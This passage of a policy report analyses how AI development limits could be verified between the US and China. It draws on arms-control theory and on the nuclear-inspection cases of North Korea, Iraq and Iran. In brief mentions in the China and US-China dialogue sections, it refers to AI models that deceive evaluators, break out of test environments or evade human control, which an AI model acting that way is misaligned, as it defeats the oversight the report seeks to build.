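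The result depends heavily on companies being able to prove their figures without loss to themselves. Suppose the loss is as bad for a company as having rivals believe its figure is 12 points higher. The companies at 0% and 10% still come forward, but the one at 20% would gain only 10 points, so it stays silent along with the two with higher figures. If the loss is equivalent to 21 points, even the company that has kept its promise has no reason to go first. If all five stay silent, rivals learn nothing from the silence of any one of them.

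### Which conditions fail for AI?

According to Hotz and Xiao, unraveling mainly requires a way to disclose information that others can verify at negligible cost. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that laws against fraud must be strong enough to stop sellers from lying, though sellers may still say nothing. No court can enforce such a law against the United States or China.

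A party may also be unable to prove that it has kept a limit. A government can show inspectors every data centre it has declared, but it cannot show them that no others exist. Many methods for proving what known chips have done are still experimental, so a company that has kept a limit may have no convincing evidence of it. If outsiders do not know whether a party has such evidence, they cannot tell whether it is hiding something or lacks the evidence to show them.

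Finally, a party may refuse because it thinks the rules are unfair. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it criticises for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. A country whose AI companies are behind could make the same complaint about a limit that preserved the leaders' advantage. Such an objection can be sincere even if the country also wants what the rules forbid. India did have an interest in nuclear weapons. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after further tests in 1998.

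### Secrets that inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control usually fails because inspections that reveal enough to rule out cheating also reveal too much about the inspected state's weaknesses. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other can respond with force, sanctions or weapons of its own. An agreement must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. It must also not give the inspecting state information that would make it worthwhile for that state to break the agreement and exploit its advantage.

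A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. On average, cheating leaves the state worse off when the chance of detection, *d*, is above 60%. But inspections that detect more cheating also reveal more targets, so suppose that attacking the inspected state is worth 5*d* − 4 to the other side. An attack becomes attractive when *d* is above 80%, so inspections with a detection rate between 60% and 80% suit both states. If the same inspections reveal more secrets, so that an attack is worth 8*d* − 4, it becomes attractive above 50%. No level of inspection can then deter cheating without also making an attack attractive, so even a state that has no wish to cheat will refuse.

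The underlying problem is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is in the building and how much outsiders already know about the country. Inspectors who visit a civilian plant in a country with a free press will learn little that a rival could not find out anyway. At a military site in a closed country, they may learn about the army's equipment, corruption or disloyal officers. A secretive government therefore has more innocent reasons to refuse, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating. It may also find it easier to cheat, but that is a reason to suspect it before it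 refuses.

A data centre that runs only a company's public chatbot has fewer secrets than one that also analyses intelligence for a government. If a state allows inspections at the first but refuses them at the second, it might be protecting secret but permitted work, or it might be hiding prohibited work where it has a plausible reason to refuse.

Historical evidence supports the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests the problem is common, but they did not choose their cases at random, so the figure does not show how often an honest state refuses an inspection.

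### Hiding weakness

A state may also refuse because it has less than its rivals think. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of some war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little help Britain could give.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) examines a more dangerous version of this situation. A small state may have acquired advanced weapons, and a big state has to decide whether to attack it. The small state can let in inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little, so neither expense nor unreliable proof can explain a refusal in this model.

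Some leaders of the big state would never attack, and others would attack whatever they believed about the small state's weapons. Opportunists would attack only if the small state were likely enough to be unarmed. Suppose an opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed state, but 5 less if the state is armed. The opportunist loses 1 by leaving an armed state alone, because that state's weapons might reach terrorists. If the chance that the state is armed is *q*, attacking is worth 2 − 5*q* and holding back is worth −*q*, so the opportunist attacks if *q* is below one half. An unarmed state that admits inspectors reduces *q* to zero and can expect an attack, whereas one that refuses may be safe.

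Armed states may not start the unraveling either, even though showing their weapons could deter attack. The big state also fears that the small state's leader is reckless enough to share the weapons, and it would rather attack a reckless leader than leave that leader armed. An armed state that reveals its weapons might look like it has such a leader. Because both armed and unarmed states can have reason to refuse, a refusal gives no information about whether a state is armed. The model has another stable outcome in which every state admits inspectors, so universal refusal is possible but not inevitable.

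Demands for inspection can therefore backfire. A weak state has less reason to pay for weapons if it can rely on its rivals' doubts about whether it is armed. If it expects inspectors to remove those doubts, it may decide to arm. Baliga and Sjöström find this only under certain conditions. When weapons are so expensive that the weak state would not buy them anyway, the big state loses nothing by insisting on inspections.

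A country with fewer chips than its rivals believe might also refuse to let anyone count them. But the comparison with weapons is loose, because nobody knows whether rumours of a secret AI project would deter an attack. Rivals who heard them might instead abandon a limit on AI development and race.

### Three inspections or seven

Parties that accept inspections in principle may still refuse particular terms. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They did not reach a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

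Suppose there had been 20 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Inspecting three tremors at random would have given a 15% chance of finding the test, and inspecting seven would have given a 35% chance. Each inspection would also have let foreign officials see another part of the Soviet Union. No seismologist could say whether three or seven was the right number, and War on the Rocks argues that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Soviet refusal of four more inspections was therefore poor evidence of a plan to test in secret.

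In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the inspectors would look for weaknesses in its other weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that American policymakers eventually found they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Refusing these inspections was therefore not an admission of guilt, since both sides had other secrets to protect.

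The United States then proposed much narrower inspections, limited to one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles. This would miss some violations, but both sides thought it good enough. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Embarrassment is another innocent reason to refuse inspection, and an AI company with poor security might refuse for the same reason.

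War on the Rocks expects better AI to make the trade-off harder. Even a series of reports confirming only that a laboratory has stayed within a limit could reveal how often it runs large experiments. Records of chip shortages and breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements to predict when a new model will be ready. A party could therefore become more reluctant to be inspected as the tools for inspecting it improve.

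The main reply is that privacy-preserving checks, such as tests in a neutral data centre, can limit what an inspection exposes by revealing only whether the declared work passed. This does not fully prevent inspectors from piecing clues together, because even a yes or no confirms that some work took place.

### How much should a refusal raise suspicion?

Bayes' rule shows how much suspicion a refusal justifies. An observer has to estimate how likely cheating was beforehand, how often cheats refuse an inspection, and how often honest parties do. Suppose the prior chance of cheating is 10%, cheats refuse 90% of the time, and honest parties refuse 50% of the time. Among 1,000 parties, 90 of the 100 cheats and 450 of the 900 honest parties would refuse. The probability that a party that refuses is cheating is therefore 90/540, or about 17%.

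If 5% of honest parties refuse, there are 45 honest refusals instead of 450, and the probability that a refusing party is cheating is 90/135, or about 67%. The table gives the results for other rates of honest refusal, with the prior and the cheats' refusal rate unchanged.

| Share of honest parties that refuse | Chance of cheating after a refusal | Chance of cheating after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
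| 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 91% | 1.1% |

How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends mostly on how often honest parties refuse. If every cheat refused, instead of nine in ten, the figure in the first row would rise only from 17% to 18%. People who treat a refusal as an admission usually think much more about why a cheat would refuse, which is easy to imagine, than about why an honest party would.

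The more secrets an inspection protects, the fewer honest reasons a party has to refuse it, so a refusal looks more suspicious. This is a strong argument for making inspections inexpensive and narrow. An inspection body can therefore learn something by offering better terms, even if the other party turns them down.

However, a cheat may also be able to safely accept a narrow inspection, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha before the Gulf War. Suppose an inspection is so limited that only 30% of cheats refuse it, along with 5% of honest parties. The chance that a party is cheating is then 40% if it refuses, instead of 67%, and 7.6% if it accepts, instead of 1.2%. Designers should therefore reduce what inspectors learn about permitted work while preserving their ability to detect forbidden work, which the missile sensor did fairly well.

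Nobody has measured how often honest governments or AI companies refuse inspections, so the percentages are illustrative. The prior also matters, as it does after an unsuccessful search. Someone who starts at 50% instead of 10% will end at 64% in the first row and 95% in the third. The calculation still shows what observers disagree about, and each side can ask the other how many honest parties it thinks would have refused the same request.

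### North Korea in 1993

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military facilities unconnected with its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

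The suspicion was sound. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The test could not show how much plutonium the country had hidden in 1993, but it left no doubt that the programme was meant to produce weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that a report confirming the country's nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against it. This is the other kind of ambiguity, in which a state conceals weapons it has.

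An honest state might have given the same reason as North Korea, since military sites do contain secrets. The case against North Korea was strong because the samples had contradicted its declaration before it refused an inspection. If the samples had made an analyst 70% confident that North Korea was cheating, the refusal would have raised that to 81%, even if half of all honest states would also have refused. The IAEA had also asked to see only two places, so North Korea could have cleared up the discrepancy without opening the rest of the country.

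### Iraq from 1998 to 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, after years of disputes over access. They did not return until November 2002. American officials took Iraq's earlier obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Iraq had no such weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

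Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein blocked inspections mainly to stay alive. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved presidential or security sites like these. In captured recordings, senior Iraqi officials discuss whether giving inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime.

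A regime hiding weapons and one hiding its leader would have blocked many of the same visits, because the same buildings and people were relevant to both. The pattern of obstruction could have helped to tell the explanations apart if weapons work and Saddam's bodyguards had been in different places.

Suppose two analysts both start with a 50% probability that Iraq is cheating, which was reasonable given how much it had concealed before. Both think 95% of cheating regimes would refuse to open their palaces. The first thinks 10% of innocent regimes would also refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. The second knows about the coup plots and thinks 80% of innocent regimes in Saddam's position would refuse, so the probability rises only to 54%. American officials seem to have reasoned more like the first analyst. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be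 refusing in order to protect the regime, but senior officials did not see how much that protection mattered to Iraq.

The American intelligence community made a related mistake about the lack of direct evidence. It expected to find little even if weapons programmes existed, because Iraq was good at concealment. This was a fair reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, but it did not support the conclusion that the programmes were continuing. Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption.

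Researchers still disagree about Saddam's motives. Baliga and Sjöström emphasise deterrence. When Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman think postwar investigators gave too much weight to explanations like this and too little to the danger of a coup.

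Either motive would have given Saddam a strong reason to act as if he were hiding weapons he didn't have. He could have had both, but they call for different remedies. If he feared spies, narrower inspections by people he trusted might have worked. If he wanted Iran and others to remain unsure, even a perfectly discreet inspection would have harmed him by showing that he had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and the war would not have happened. Given this second possible motive, that claim looks too confident.

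### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, and in September it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by then. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

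Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists 13 that the 2025 attacks did not affect, including three units of the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors had access only to Bushehr during the period the report covers. They still had access only to Bushehr in November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The four countries argued that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

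Inspectors can no longer say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is or whether anyone has moved it. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began, and had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If enriched further to weapons grade, about 90%, the stockpile would be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

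The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the IAEA as saying in November that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This means that the IAEA cannot give the assurance that inspections exist to provide, not that it has found a diversion. Other governments have good reason to worry about the lack of assurance even if Iran's refusal is not evidence of a bomb programme.

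Iran's stated reasons closely match the transparency–security trade-off. It says that inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks, and that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work. In a note on the November report, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna argued that the United States would inevitably learn what the IAEA learned, through its seat on the agency's board, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information for new attacks. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This does not show that inspectors supplied targets, but a government with nothing to hide might well refuse inspections for the same reasons. Iran's refusal since June 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a weapons programme.

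It also exposes a weakness in a common remedy that Coe and Vaynman suggest, which is to have a third party inspect both sides and reveal only whether they have complied. The IAEA is supposed to be such a third party, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, has told Iran that inspectors will try to protect confidential information. A state that does not believe this will see little difference between being inspected by the IAEA and being inspected by its enemies.

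The best reasons to suspect Iran are separate from its refusal to be inspected. Before the attacks, Grossi reported that Iran had failed to explain uranium particles at three undeclared sites. According to UN News (2025), the IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in March 2026 that there was no credible civilian justification for so much highly enriched uranium. Iran says that its programme is peaceful.

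Iran also began restricting inspectors long before the June 2025 bombing, so fear of bombing after that date cannot explain its first restrictions. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol's wider inspections and the rule on early reporting of new plants. The dispute over the 2015 nuclear agreement partly explains these steps. The United States had abandoned the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran responded by increasingly breaching the agreement's limits. Even so, the loss of access has left the IAEA unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

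The most troubling refusal concerns an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks started, and they have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

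In February 2026 the IAEA offered to begin by examining the plant's design, either at the site or at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. For a country expecting more air strikes, the plant's location may be the most valuable secret, so even an honest party might refuse a check as narrow and easy as a meeting in Tehran. The IAEA also reported regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but satellite images cannot show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, repairing damage or doing something else.

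Iran has also used access to bargain. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum which, according to Grossi, explicitly stated that the IAEA would supervise work on nuclear material. KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* reports that American officials said Iran had agreed to inspections, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran would discuss access to the damaged sites only as part of a final agreement, after practical steps to lift all sanctions. A government might withhold access to win concessions from its rivals whether or not it was hiding a violation.

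Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors. The ten facilities outside Bushehr that escaped the 2025 attacks would be a sensible place to start. The IAEA already knows where they are, so inspecting them would reveal less to an attacker than inspecting the missing plant or the uranium store. If Iran still refused even those visits after the threats had credibly ended, fear of attack would be a much less convincing explanation.

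## Which governments and companies refuse scrutiny now, and what can the others do?

Governments and companies have rejected limits in advance, declined to sign joint statements or withheld particular evidence. No government has turned away AI inspectors as Iran has turned away nuclear inspectors, because no treaty gives AI inspectors the right to visit.

### Washington's objections

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. His reason was that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg of the State Department similarly argued in June that governments should approach AI as an opportunity and not mainly as something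 to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China.

Kratsios gave further reasons at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He wanted each country's own representatives to make its laws, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, so countries should share good practice and build expertise at home, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

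President Trump gave a simpler reason on 26 September. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Kratsios's objection to a world regulator would still allow a reciprocal deal with China that Congress approves and American inspectors help to carry out. Trump's objection rules out even that deal. It would stop applying only if the United States lost its lead, and China could then make the same objection.

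The United States has joined some international statements and expressed support for some regulation, but none of this commits it to let another country check anything. It signed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, as did China and every other G7 country, after staying out of the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* adds that Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

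### What China regulates and what it distrusts

China regulates AI more tightly at home. Its binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. Some companies must also pass a security assessment and file documents before launch. But the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these duties apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. The rules may therefore not cover a model that a company trains only for its own research, and such models matter most to a limit on development. Zhao sees a similar gap for models whose parameters anyone can download, since publishing them may not clearly count as providing a service.

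Chinese officials recognise the dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to stay inside a laboratory while a model is in training. American law doesn't give them that right either, and Amodei's evaluators would have it only if Congress passed his proposal.

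China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American executives' September calls for slower development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Zhao thinks the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on any specific mechanism. Amodei had proposed both a slower pace and measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Beijing would have reason to distrust that proposal even if it wanted a slower pace.

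China also distrusts hardware that could make verification easier. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. As Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and shut down remotely. Whether or not the accusation was true, treaty designers do want chips that report their location, among other tools. China is unlikely to accept such a feature if an American company designs it and Washington can use it on its own. A version that engineers from both countries had inspected, and that could shut down a chip only with both governments' approval, would address more of China's objection.

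China's own proposals favour international institutions. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China and without the United States. At the Security Council in September, ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, as dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Fu asked for a global framework based on consensus. But China did not sign a Norwegian and Finnish call for international controls on frontier models, The Irish Times noted in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Consensus would let any member, including China, block a check it disliked.

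### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2026, after Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York to set it up. Bessent also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and said Washington wanted "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". Six days later Trump said he was not looking to open anything up, so the administration seems divided over how much China may see.

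On 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue, which the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted the technology left "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Xi's public remarks were about keeping AI under human control.

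Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers testing methods among the most useful things to exchange, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Better tests would help both countries even if neither let the other test its models.

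As of 17 November, neither government had told the public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, IAPS, another think tank, proposes a coordinating group with technical subgroups, which would include company representatives and review each incident afterwards. Such a review might be the first time officials of one country question the other's account of its own AI systems, which would be a small step towards verification.

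Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described it as an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and said it had nothing to do with competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It extends a November 2024 agreement on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested building on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. It would be very hard to check, because satellite images and chip counts can't show whether an officer really made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

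Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western scholars. They ask how governments can turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Resident auditors, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps seem to be examples of the three. The scholars also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, which bears directly on the dispute over Nvidia's chips. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

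### Who has refused what?

At the Security Council, two American chief executives asked for more international scrutiny than their own government would accept. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and Dario Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A company risks little by making such requests when its government is certain to reject them, so its conduct at home is better evidence of whether it would accept scrutiny.

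The companies' record on outside checks is mixed. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but withdrew the planned check of how it divided its compute. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. But both had agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, so not signing does not show that they reject outside checks in general.

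| | Response to limits | Response to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses to slow down or accept a global regulator | No known request from China to inspect; Trump opposes opening up American AI work |
| China | Dismissed calls for a slower pace; has not answered a specific proposal | No known American request to inspect; its own regulators can inspect public services |
| Anthropic | Asks for legal limits on all frontier companies | Admits evaluators, but withdrew one question |
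| Google and Meta | Did not sign the Paris Call | Agreed to hire outside auditors |

Published accounts of the US-China talks mention no request by either side to inspect the other's data centres, so they give no evidence that either has refused. Even an actual refusal would be hard to interpret. Neither country has yet had to answer a narrow, reciprocal offer, and making one would be an easy way to learn more about both.

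### Does one holdout make restraint pointless?

A holdout is a state or company that declines to join a limit or to accept checks on its compliance. Many opponents of restraint argue that a single capable holdout makes a limit pointless, because it will build what the others have given up. Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes first.

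Whether this is right depends on how far behind the holdout is and how fast it can continue alone. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and, without restraint, would reach a dangerous level of AI in *D* months. If the leader stops and the holdout continues at a fraction *h* of its old pace, the holdout catches up after *L*/*h* months and reaches the dangerous level after (*L* + *D*)/*h* months. In the table, *D* is 12 months.

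| Leader's head start | Holdout's pace | Holdout draws level after | Holdout reaches danger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | unchanged | 6 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | half | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | unchanged | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | half | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | unchanged | 24 months | 36 months |

In every row the danger arrives later than the 12 months it would take without restraint. Someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI, whoever builds it, gains time even from a holdout that does not slow down at all. Someone who mainly fears a rival's dominance will look at the third column, and may well prefer to keep racing. Much of the quarrel over holdouts is really a disagreement about which of these dangers is worse. (If AI doubled the holdout's speed, as METR estimates has roughly happened at Anthropic, the times in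 the rows with an unchanged pace would halve, and a six-month lead would no longer buy any delay beyond the original 12 months.)

Trump puts the American lead at one to two years, while ChinaTalk estimates six or seven months, and politicians have reasons to overstate or understate it. But a long lead is a poor argument against restraint. If Trump is right, the United States could stop for six months and still be at least six months ahead.

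The argument is much stronger when the holdout is the leader. If China stops and the United States continues, the dangerous level still arrives after 12 months. Similarly, within a country, a company that pauses alone while an equally capable rival is two months behind delays the danger by only two months, which helps explain why Amodei has asked Congress to bind every frontier company at once.

A holdout's chip supply determines how long it can keep up its pace. With 10,000 H100e running at half of peak speed, a small state could repeat the training run behind GPT-4 in about seven weeks, but a run a hundred times larger would take nearly 13 years. China has far more, about 2.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's estimate. But each step up in capability has needed a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a country that cannot add chips quickly would probably slow down even if it wanted to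 race.

During an American pause, Chinese developers might also slow down because they could no longer learn from new American models, as ChinaTalk's estimates imply. American officials accuse Chinese companies of systematically training on the outputs of American models, which Beijing denies. Chinese developers could use existing outputs to catch up with the American models, but surpassing them would be harder. Officials who make this accusation and also insist that China would race ahead during a pause are making claims that are hard to reconcile.

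Zhao argues that financial pressure could speed up AI development or slow it down. A company that needs to show investors growth has reason to release products faster, while one that cannot pay for its compute may postpone training. A government that saw its rival stop might spend more in the hope of taking the lead. The United States has never slowed down, so nobody has tested how China would respond.

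### Paying countries to join

Earlier treaties gave members something in return for accepting inspections. The IAEA helps with peaceful nuclear energy, and the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty supports peaceful chemistry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could similarly include sharing safe applications of AI.

If members lose a benefit when they are caught cheating, checks can deter cheating with a lower chance of detection. In the earlier example, a party gained 5 by breaking the limit secretly and 4 by keeping it, so inspectors needed a better than one in three chance of catching it in time. If membership brings an extra benefit of *b*, which a party caught cheating loses, that threshold falls to 1/(3 + *b*). A benefit worth 1 lowers it to one in four, and a benefit worth 2 lowers it to one in five.

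The difficulty is finding a benefit that does not help the recipient break the agreement. Iraq, for example, planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors regularly checked. Sharing chips would be more dangerous than giving access to a finished model over the internet, because the provider can switch that access off. Such access might be reason enough for a poor country to join, but it would be worth little to China, which makes capable models itself. China would probably value chips more, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two governments discussed AI in September.

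### Withholding chips

Governments can deny chips to a holdout without its consent. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the H200, and only with a licence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access, to stop Chinese companies getting round the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to China is abroad, so closing off all of it would hurt China. Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules.

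Chinese commentators reply that further curbs would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent's remarks give this some support, since he said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own range of chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Denying chips to a holdout may therefore slow it for some years but make it harder to slow later.

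Denying China chips makes verification harder because it encourages a separate Chinese supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor. The controls also give a government little reason to join a limit if it expects them to continue anyway. Offering to relax them in stages, as inspections succeed, would give China a reason to join and to help stop the smuggling that already weakens them. However, Washington would have to accept that some chips might end up in forbidden work.

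### Sanctions

Sanctions are an early step in MIRI's draft treaty. Governments can increase them gradually and lift them after a mistake, but sanctions have a mixed record. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes while under sanctions, whereas Iran responded to them by breaching the 2015 nuclear agreement.

A large economy can also retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need. American officials were still negotiating to restore the supply in September 2026. China has promised to respond again if the United States targets Chinese AI companies. Sanctions are therefore a more practical threat against a small holdout or a single company than against China. To sanction the United States, the other countries would have to act together, and many of them depend on it for protection and technology.

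### A limit with an end date

Parties that fear a holdout could agree to a limit that lasts only while they remain ahead. A leader that is *L* months ahead and wants to keep a lead of at least *F* months can stop for (*L* − *F*)/*h* months, where *h* is the holdout's pace as a fraction of its full pace. For example, a leader 12 months ahead that insists on a lead of six can stop for six months if the holdout continues at full pace, or for a year if the holdout's pace halves. The leader does not have to trust the holdout, but it must be able to measure the gap.

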